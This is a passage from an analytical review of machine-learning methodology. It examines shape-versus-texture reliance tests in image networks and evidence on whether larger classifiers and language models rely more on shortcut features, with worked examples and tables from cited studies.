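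This also weakens one criticism of the suppression test. Kim and colleagues converted the test's results into a preference score, which didn't show the expected increase in shape preference after training designed to promote shape. But training that makes shape more useful to a network doesn't necessarily make the network more dependent on it.

### Matching the strength of suppression

We can conclude that a network needs shape more than texture only if the two were suppressed equally strongly. Burgert and colleagues checked their transformations with low-level measures and found that shuffling a 6 × 6 grid left only 18% of the shape measure intact, while the bilateral filter left 52% of the texture measure. Shuffling may therefore have reduced accuracy more just because it removed more information. However, the two percentages aren't directly comparable, because one describes edges and the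 other fine detail.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, proposed a common scale. Their Semantic Degradation Index (SDI) estimates how much harder a transformation makes it to tell the categories apart:

1. Describe every unaltered image with a fixed set of handcrafted features, which record patterns of different sizes and orientations in each part of the image.
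2. Use these descriptions to find the combinations of features that best separate the 16 categories.
3. Calculate the separability J, which is the spread between the category averages divided by the spread of images within each category.
4. Describe the suppressed images in the same way, without refitting anything, and calculate J again.

The index is then

SDI = 1 − J_suppressed / J_clean.

If separability falls from 4 to 3, the SDI is 0.25. An SDI of 0 means the categories are as easy to separate as before.

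Jiang and colleagues suppressed texture with Gaussian blur and shape with grid distortion, which bends the image smoothly instead of cutting it up. They applied both at many strengths and compared retained accuracy at strengths where the two had similar SDI values. All five CNNs retained less accuracy under blur than under grid distortion. They conclude that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of the result from unmatched suppression.

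### Does matching explain the reversal?

Matching may have corrected an unfair comparison, but Jiang and colleagues also replaced both transformations used in the main experiment by Burgert and colleagues. Jiang and colleagues' results before matching show how much the replacement mattered.

| Network | Accuracy retained under blur | Accuracy retained under distortion |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 64% | 72% |
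| ConvNeXt | 64% | 75% |
| EfficientNet | 75% | 73% |
| InceptionV3 | 67% | 70% |
| MobileNetV4 | 71% | 72% |

Before matching, four of the five CNNs lost more accuracy under blur, although the difference for MobileNetV4 was only about one point. At these strengths, matching was needed to reverse the order only for EfficientNet, so most of the contrast with the earlier study was present without it.

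The new method of suppressing shape probably matters most. ResNet-50 retained 28% of its accuracy after local shuffling in the earlier study and 72% after distortion in this one. With texture suppressed, the figure fell from 80% to 64%. These changes are only a rough guide because the two studies may have used different versions of ResNet-50 and different images. Burgert and colleagues repeated their comparison of image domains using Gaussian blur to suppress texture and rotated patches to suppress shape. They found similar patterns, which suggests that blur alone does not reverse the result.

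Distortion reduced the edge measures even more than shuffling did, leaving 12% of the shape measure intact compared with 18% after shuffling. Yet ResNet-50 did far better on the distorted images, probably because these measures compare edges at the same position in both images. Bending an image moves its edges but leaves contours connected, so an object can remain recognisable. Jiang and colleagues similarly note that moving an image sideways by five pixels sharply lowers its edge scores, although the object looks the same.

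Blur also removes some shape information. It left 68% of the shape measure intact, compared with 80% for the bilateral filter, so some of the accuracy lost under blur may come from weaker contours rather than missing texture.

#### Problems with the index

The index depends on what its handcrafted features can detect. Suppose a network loses the same amount of accuracy from blur and distortion at each of three strengths.

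| Strength | Accuracy retained under either | SDI of blur | SDI of distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 90% | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Medium | 70% | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Strong | 50% | 0.3 | 0.4 |

At an SDI of 0.3, the network retains 50% under blur and 70% under distortion, so it appears to rely more on texture. If the handcrafted features were more sensitive to blur than to distortion, the last two columns would swap and the network would appear to rely more on shape, even though its behaviour would be the same.

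The index may overstate the damage from distortion, because the handcrafted features record where patterns occur, and moving a contour can change them even if the object remains recognisable. If so, the index will match mild distortion with severe blur. Calculating the index for the image moved by five pixels would be a simple check.

Another problem is that Jiang and colleagues fitted the index to the same 800 clean images they used to calculate J_clean. With up to 512 dimensions, the fitted combinations can separate those images much better than new images from the same categories. If J were 4 on the fitted images and 1 on new photographs, the new photographs would have an SDI of 0.75 even without any suppression. The index may therefore partly measure how far an image's description has moved from the original. Fitting the index on one set of images and calculating both values of J on another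 would avoid this.

Jiang and colleagues report broadly similar trends with three other measures of separability, which makes it less likely that the result comes from a peculiarity of the formula. If all the measures use the same handcrafted features, however, a problem with those features could still explain the trends. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion depends on the transformations, networks, dataset and features they chose.

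These problems matter less when we compare networks on the same suppressed images, because the suppression strength is then identical for all of them. Before matching, the study's five vision transformers retained on average 84% of their accuracy under blur and 84% under distortion, compared with 68% and 72% for the CNNs. The evidence that these five transformers were more robust is therefore stronger than the evidence that CNNs rely more on texture. But the comparison doesn't show that architecture caused the difference, since modern training also made ResNet-50 much more robust in the earlier study.

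### An experiment that could settle the dispute

A better experiment would test every combination of the old and new transformations on the same networks. It would use two texture suppressions (the bilateral filter and Gaussian blur) and two shape suppressions (shuffling and distortion), each at many strengths. The images should not be ones that a ResNet-50 classifies especially easily, and each network's most probable class should count as its answer.

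| Possible explanation for the reversal | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Matching the strengths | The original pair, filter and shuffling, points to texture once matched |
| Replacing the filter with blur | Blur and shuffling point to texture even without matching |
| Replacing shuffling with distortion | The filter and distortion point to texture even without matching |
| The handcrafted features in the index | The result changes when a different index sets the strengths |

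More than one explanation could be right. For the last test, researchers could match the suppressions by how much accuracy people lose. Global-shape and texture suppression are already close to matched in the data from Burgert and colleagues, where people retained 0.97 of their accuracy under the first and 0.98 under the second. Of the 12 networks, 11 lost more accuracy under texture suppression than under global-shape suppression. But people made so few extra mistakes in either condition that the match is rough, and the experiment would need stronger versions of both suppressions.

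The method should also give correct results for networks whose reliance on shape or texture we already know. Hermann and colleagues trained some networks to classify cue-conflict images by shape and others to classify the same images by texture. If a matched suppression test can't distinguish these two kinds of network, we shouldn't trust its result for an ordinary ResNet-50.

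## Do larger classifiers rely more on shortcuts?

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the class in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Some researchers have found that larger models rely on shortcuts more than smaller ones, while others have found that they rely on them less or about equally. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the researchers trained the models and balanced the data. Some of it comes from measuring shortcut reliance with scores that also depend on accuracy.

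### Worst-group error

The usual test divides the data by both class and shortcut. In Waterbirds, a popular image dataset for this test, the classes are landbirds and waterbirds, and the shortcut is the background. Most landbirds appear on land and most waterbirds on water, but a small group of landbirds appears on water and a small group of waterbirds on land. A classifier that relies on the background will do badly on those two small groups. Researchers measure the error rate in each of the four groups and call the highest the worst-group error.

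The worst-group error also depends on the classifier's skill and prevalence. Suppose a version of the example classifier adds 1 to the log-odds when the shortcut points to the positive class and subtracts 1 when it points to the negative class. Within each class, x is unrelated to the shortcut. The table gives the error rates among positives. The last column is also the worst-group error.

| Version of the example classifier | Shortcut agrees with class | Shortcut conflicts with class |
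|---|---|---|
| Ignores shortcut, p = 0.50 | 0.159 | 0.159 |
| Uses shortcut, p = 0.50 | 0.067 | 0.309 |
| Ignores shortcut, class means at 0.25 and −0.25, p = 0.50 | 0.401 | 0.401 |
| Ignores shortcut, p = 0.05 | 0.682 | 0.682 |
| Uses shortcut, p = 0.05 | 0.489 | 0.835 |

At 5% prevalence, a classifier that ignores the shortcut has more than twice the worst-group error of one that uses it on balanced classes. The gap between the two columns is a better sign of reliance because it is zero when the classifier ignores the shortcut. But the size of the gap also changes with prevalence, from 0.242 to 0.346. In real data, the groups may also differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to the shortcut.

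Taking the highest of several error rates exaggerates the error when groups are small. If the true error is 0.20 in all four groups and each has 50 test examples, the measured worst-group error averages about 0.26.

### Larger models did worse under reweighting

In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) varied model size while keeping the training data fixed. They reweighted the examples, dividing each one's loss by its group's share of that data so that all groups counted equally.

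The researchers ran three experiments. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, they trained ResNet-10 networks (widths 1 to 96) to recognise blond hair, with gender as the shortcut. On Waterbirds, they passed the activations of a fixed ResNet-18 through 1 to 10,000 random features and fitted a logistic regression to the result. The third experiment used the same kind of model on 3,000 synthetic examples, 90% of which followed the shortcut.

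| Dataset | Lowest worst-group error, smaller models | Worst-group error, models large enough to fit all training data |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% (width 1) | Over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% (90 random features) | 42.4% at best |
| Synthetic | 28.5% | About 55% |

Average error fell as the models grew, so overall accuracy alone would have hidden the problem. The synthetic data give the clearest evidence that the shortcut was responsible. The two classes were equally common, which rules out prevalence as the cause, and larger models no longer did worse when the researchers replaced the shortcut with noise.

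Sagawa and colleagues suggest that large models tend towards solutions that require memorising fewer training examples. In the synthetic data, the shortcut is nearly free of noise but wrong for 300 of the 3,000 examples. The core feature is noisy, and a classifier using it alone would get about 476 wrong. Relying on the shortcut therefore leaves fewer examples to memorise. If only half the examples followed the shortcut, it would leave 1,500 exceptions, and relying on the core feature would require less memorisation. Consistent with this, the effect of model size reversed when the groups were equal, and large models had a lower worst-group error than any small one.

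Cutting every group to the size of the smallest also reversed the effect. This left only 3.4% of the CelebA training data, but a large network trained on it had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best reweighted network. Their average errors were almost the same, at 11.1% and 11.3%.

Without reweighting or discarding training examples, models of every size did badly, with worst-group error above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds. So the small models did well only with reweighting, and large models lost that benefit. Once a model fits every training example, giving some of them more weight changes little. The result is better evidence that reweighting fails in large models than that size itself increases reliance on shortcuts.

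### Pre-training and class balance

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, tested plain training, without reweighting, on several families of image and language models. Larger models never had a clearly higher error on the worst group. On Waterbirds, the worst-group error of a pre-trained ResNet was about 18% lower with 152 layers than with 18. Larger pre-trained models also did better on MultiNLI, where models decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and can use negation words as a shortcut. Size made little difference on CelebA or for models trained from scratch.

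Sagawa and colleagues also found no harm from size under plain training. But a lower worst-group error may only mean the larger model is better at the task in general. *AGRO* (2022) reports that larger models and better pre-training raised both average and worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI, while the gap between them stayed the same. Even a constant gap is open to interpretation, because the ratio of worst-group error to average error rises as both fall.

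LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, added class balance to the comparison. They fine-tuned six sizes of ConvNeXt-V2, an image network, and five sizes of BERT, ranging from 3.4 million to 101 million parameters. All sizes within a family had the same pre-training data. The larger class was 3.3 times the size of the smaller one in Waterbirds, 5.7 times in CelebA and 7.9 times in CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not.

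With suitable class balancing, larger models generally had better worst-group accuracy. The gains reached 12 percentage points among models that fitted all their training data and 40 points among those that didn't. With no balancing or an unsuitable method, increasing model size made no difference or lowered worst-group accuracy, most severely on CivilComments. When LaBonte and colleagues repeated Pham and colleagues' ResNet experiments with balanced classes, the benefit of size became much stronger on Waterbirds. On CelebA, balancing raised worst-group accuracy at every size but did not change the trend.

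No single balancing method worked on every dataset. Discarding landbirds from Waterbirds at random also removes some of the few landbirds on water. Sampling the rarer class more often avoids this, but on CelebA and CivilComments it caused worst-group accuracy to collapse during long training, probably because the networks memorised the few examples they saw repeatedly.

Balancing also makes classifiers more likely to predict the rarer class. This can lower the worst-group error even if their reliance on the shortcut doesn't change, as the table for the example classifier shows. Reporting the error gap between groups of the same class would help distinguish this effect from a change in reliance.

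### Reliance compared with an optimal classifier

Worst-group error treats any use of the shortcut as a fault, but the best classifier for the training data may use it too. Hermann and colleagues, in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, therefore subtract the reliance of an optimal classifier:

shortcut bias = model's reliance − optimal classifier's reliance.

They test each classifier on 900 evenly spaced combinations of the two features. Provided its decisions match each feature at least half the time, their reliance score is

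reliance = 2 × (share of decisions matching the shortcut − share matching the core feature).

A score of 1 means that the classifier follows only the shortcut, and −1 means that it follows only the core feature. In their data, the core feature is right 90% of the time and the correlation between the features within each class is 0.6. If the shortcut is right 85% of the time, the optimal classifier scores about −0.67. A network that scores −0.20 still follows the core feature more often than the shortcut, but its shortcut bias, the difference between its score and the optimal one, is 0.47. If the shortcut were also right 90% of the time, the optimal score would be 0 and the same network would have a bias of −0.20. Subtracting the optimal score removes the reliance that the shortcut's predictive value justifies and leaves the part due to the model and how easily it can extract each feature.

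Hermann and colleagues found that bias increased with network depth when they made the shortcut 64 times as strong as the core feature. All the networks had the same data with equally common classes, and the bias score uses only the networks' decisions, so overconfidence can't affect it. But they did not match the networks' accuracy, and they used one default training recipe, which may suit some depths better than others. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that training with larger steps makes networks more robust to shortcuts, so a recipe that favours one depth could produce a difference that looks like an effect of size.

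Networks with nonlinear activations (ReLU or tanh) also had a larger bias than linear networks of the same width and depth, and a single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce a bias. In a mathematical analysis of very wide two-layer networks, Hermann and colleagues found that when two features are equally predictive, a ReLU network is more sensitive to the stronger one, while a linear network is equally sensitive to both. A small nonlinear network can therefore be more biased than a large linear one.

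How easily a network can extract a feature is partly related to how well the feature predicts the class. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that networks learned a shortcut more easily when it correlated more strongly with the class. Subtracting the optimal classifier's reliance may therefore not remove all the influence of predictive value from the bias.

### Size can act like regularisation

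In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) connect model size to regularisation, which penalises large weights. They give a model the shortcut from one example and the core feature from an unrelated one, then measure how strongly the model's output varies with the first example's label. This measure is zero if the model ignores the shortcut.

In linear regression with enough data, the measure averages zero without regularisation but not with it. Suppose the outcome equals the core feature, the shortcut has a correlation of 0.8 with it, and both features have a variance of 1. Without a penalty, the best weights are 1 for the core feature and 0 for the shortcut. If we add half the sum of the squared weights to the expected squared error, the best weights become 0.53 and 0.25. Using both correlated features lowers the penalty because each weight can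 be smaller.

Bombari and Mondelli prove that the penalty with the lowest test loss lies in a range where a stronger penalty increases reliance on the shortcut. Tuning a model for accuracy on data like its training set can therefore increase its reliance. They also show that a model with many random features behaves like a regularised linear model whose penalty depends on the first model's size. So changing a model's size may affect reliance in the same way as changing the penalty.

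Sagawa and colleagues found that regularisation had the opposite effect, lowering the worst-group error of large reweighted models. The two results are compatible because only Sagawa and colleagues used reweighting. A strong penalty prevents their models from memorising the training data, so reweighting still has an effect. In the models Bombari and Mondelli study, which are not reweighted, the penalty mainly spreads weight onto the correlated shortcut.

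### Shortcuts in prompts

Language models can pick up a shortcut from the examples in a prompt, without further training. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* that larger models exploit such shortcuts more. They gave models four labelled examples in a prompt and added a trigger, either a common word or a neutral sentence, to every example with one particular label. They then added the trigger to test examples with a different label and measured how far accuracy fell.

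Part of the evidence is that the trigger word lowered accuracy by an average of 34 points in GPT2-large but only 1 point in GPT2-base. However, GPT2-base was only about 51% accurate on two-class tasks without a trigger, so it had barely learned the tasks from the examples. It could still follow a trigger in some cases, such as on product reviews, where the trigger sentence cut its accuracy from 52% to 10%.

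Meta's OPT models allow a better comparison because all of them could do the tasks. The table averages the results over four datasets and adds retained accuracy. The results need no correction for chance because a model that always followed the trigger would get every altered example wrong.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Points lost, word | Points lost, sentence | Accuracy retained, word | Accuracy retained, sentence |
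|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 84.1% | 8.8 | 29.6 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| OPT-2.7B | 82.7% | 5.4 | 30.9 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| OPT-6.7B | 86.8% | 9.4 | 29.5 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| OPT-13B | 90.0% | 18.9 | 32.9 | 0.79 | 0.63 |

When the trigger was the word, the largest model relied on the shortcut most, even after we correct for its higher accuracy. The other three models showed no steady trend. When the trigger was the sentence, the small difference in points lost almost disappeared after the same correction. On product reviews, the largest model lost the fewest points to the sentence.

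It is also unclear how much a model should rely on the trigger. In the prompt, the trigger predicts the label just as accurately as the meaning of the text does, and the examples give the model no reason to ignore it. If a larger model relies on the trigger more, that may be partly because it is better at learning from a few examples.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a task about whether a bet was worth taking. The examples in the prompt are correctly labelled but misleading, and the test question concerns a bet whose outcome doesn't match its expected value. Scores start near chance and fall below it at about 10²² training operations. This suggests that the models follow the misleading pattern instead of guessing. But training operations increase with both model size and the amount of training data, so the result doesn't isolate the effect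 of size.

### Recent comparisons within model families

*Better and Worse with Scale* (2026) measured how much a distracting word's logit rises when the word appears in the prompt. The table compares the smallest and largest models tested from Pythia, a family of language models trained on the same text.

| Kind of context | 410 million parameters | 12 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Related | 4.78 | 3.69 |
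| Counterfactual | 4.85 | 2.06 |
| Irrelevant | 2.09 | 2.72 |
| Random | 1.68 | 2.78 |

The larger model was less susceptible to false or related information but more susceptible to irrelevant or random words. Raw logits are not comparable between models of different confidence, but a difference in scale would move all four numbers in the same direction, so the opposite trends must have another cause. A second model family, Cerebras-GPT, showed the same trends.

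Other studies find no consistent effect of size. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) compared Tülu 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on the same data. All three learned accidental patterns from the data, such as giving short answers in Malay or Indonesian. The smallest followed these patterns most consistently, but there was no clear trend across the three sizes.

*The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) studied models that score answers to questions about images and can take the shortcut of judging from only the text or only the image. Accuracy rose as model size increased from 2 to 8 billion parameters, but every size did poorly on the hardest unfamiliar data. A training method designed to reduce reliance on the shortcut raised accuracy on unfamiliar data by 6.4, 6.8 and 10.4 points in the 2-, 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. The largest model may have relied on the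 shortcut most, or it may just have made better use of the method.

A smaller model can also beat a larger one for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) examined 375 cases in which the smaller of two models that process images and text did better. Asking for step-by-step reasoning eliminated the smaller model's median advantage, but in about a quarter of the cases it still had a clear advantage. The paper lists sensitivity to plausible wrong answers as one possible cause, but also notes that larger models may have seen different training data and more of the test questions. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) found that even the strongest of 15 such models often relied on shortcuts, but this doesn't show that model size caused the reliance.

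### What the comparisons held fixed

| Study | Data shared by all sizes | Class balance | Measure | Effect of greater size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | All training data | Groups reweighted | Worst-group error | Harmful, but helpful after discarding data |
| Pham and colleagues | Task data | As in each dataset | Worst-group error | Helpful or neutral |
| LaBonte and colleagues | Pre-training and task data | Varied | Worst-group accuracy | Helpful with suitable balancing |
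| Hermann and colleagues | All training data | Equal | Decisions, relative to optimal | More bias with depth |
| Tang and colleagues | Task data | Not varied | Fall in accuracy | Harmful at 13B with the word, little effect with the sentence |
| *Better and Worse with Scale* | All text, for Pythia | Not applicable | Change in logits | Depends on the distractor |
| *Chunky Post-Training* | Fine-tuning data | Not applicable | Change in behaviour | No clear trend |

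Calibration matters less for the measures based on decisions than for the logits. Accuracy is the bigger problem, because none of the first five studies compared small and large models of equal accuracy. Researchers could do so by stopping the larger model's training when it reaches the smaller one's accuracy. This would also shorten its training, so they should check whether reliance changes as a model trains.

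Another approach is to count only the cases in which the model can do the task. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) measures a different kind of reliance, how often a language model's answer follows an edited step in its reasoning, using only problems on which the model's original steps were correct. Larger models followed the edited steps more often. From 4 billion parameters upwards, the scores of Qwen3 versions with and without post-training differed by less than 0.03. At 1.7 billion, they differed by 0.278, but one version got the original steps right on 53% of problems and the other on 93%. Differences in skill can therefore still affect the score despite the restriction, partly because the weaker model's correct cases may be easier. For shortcuts, it would be safer to test both models on examples that both classify correctly when the shortcut is absent.
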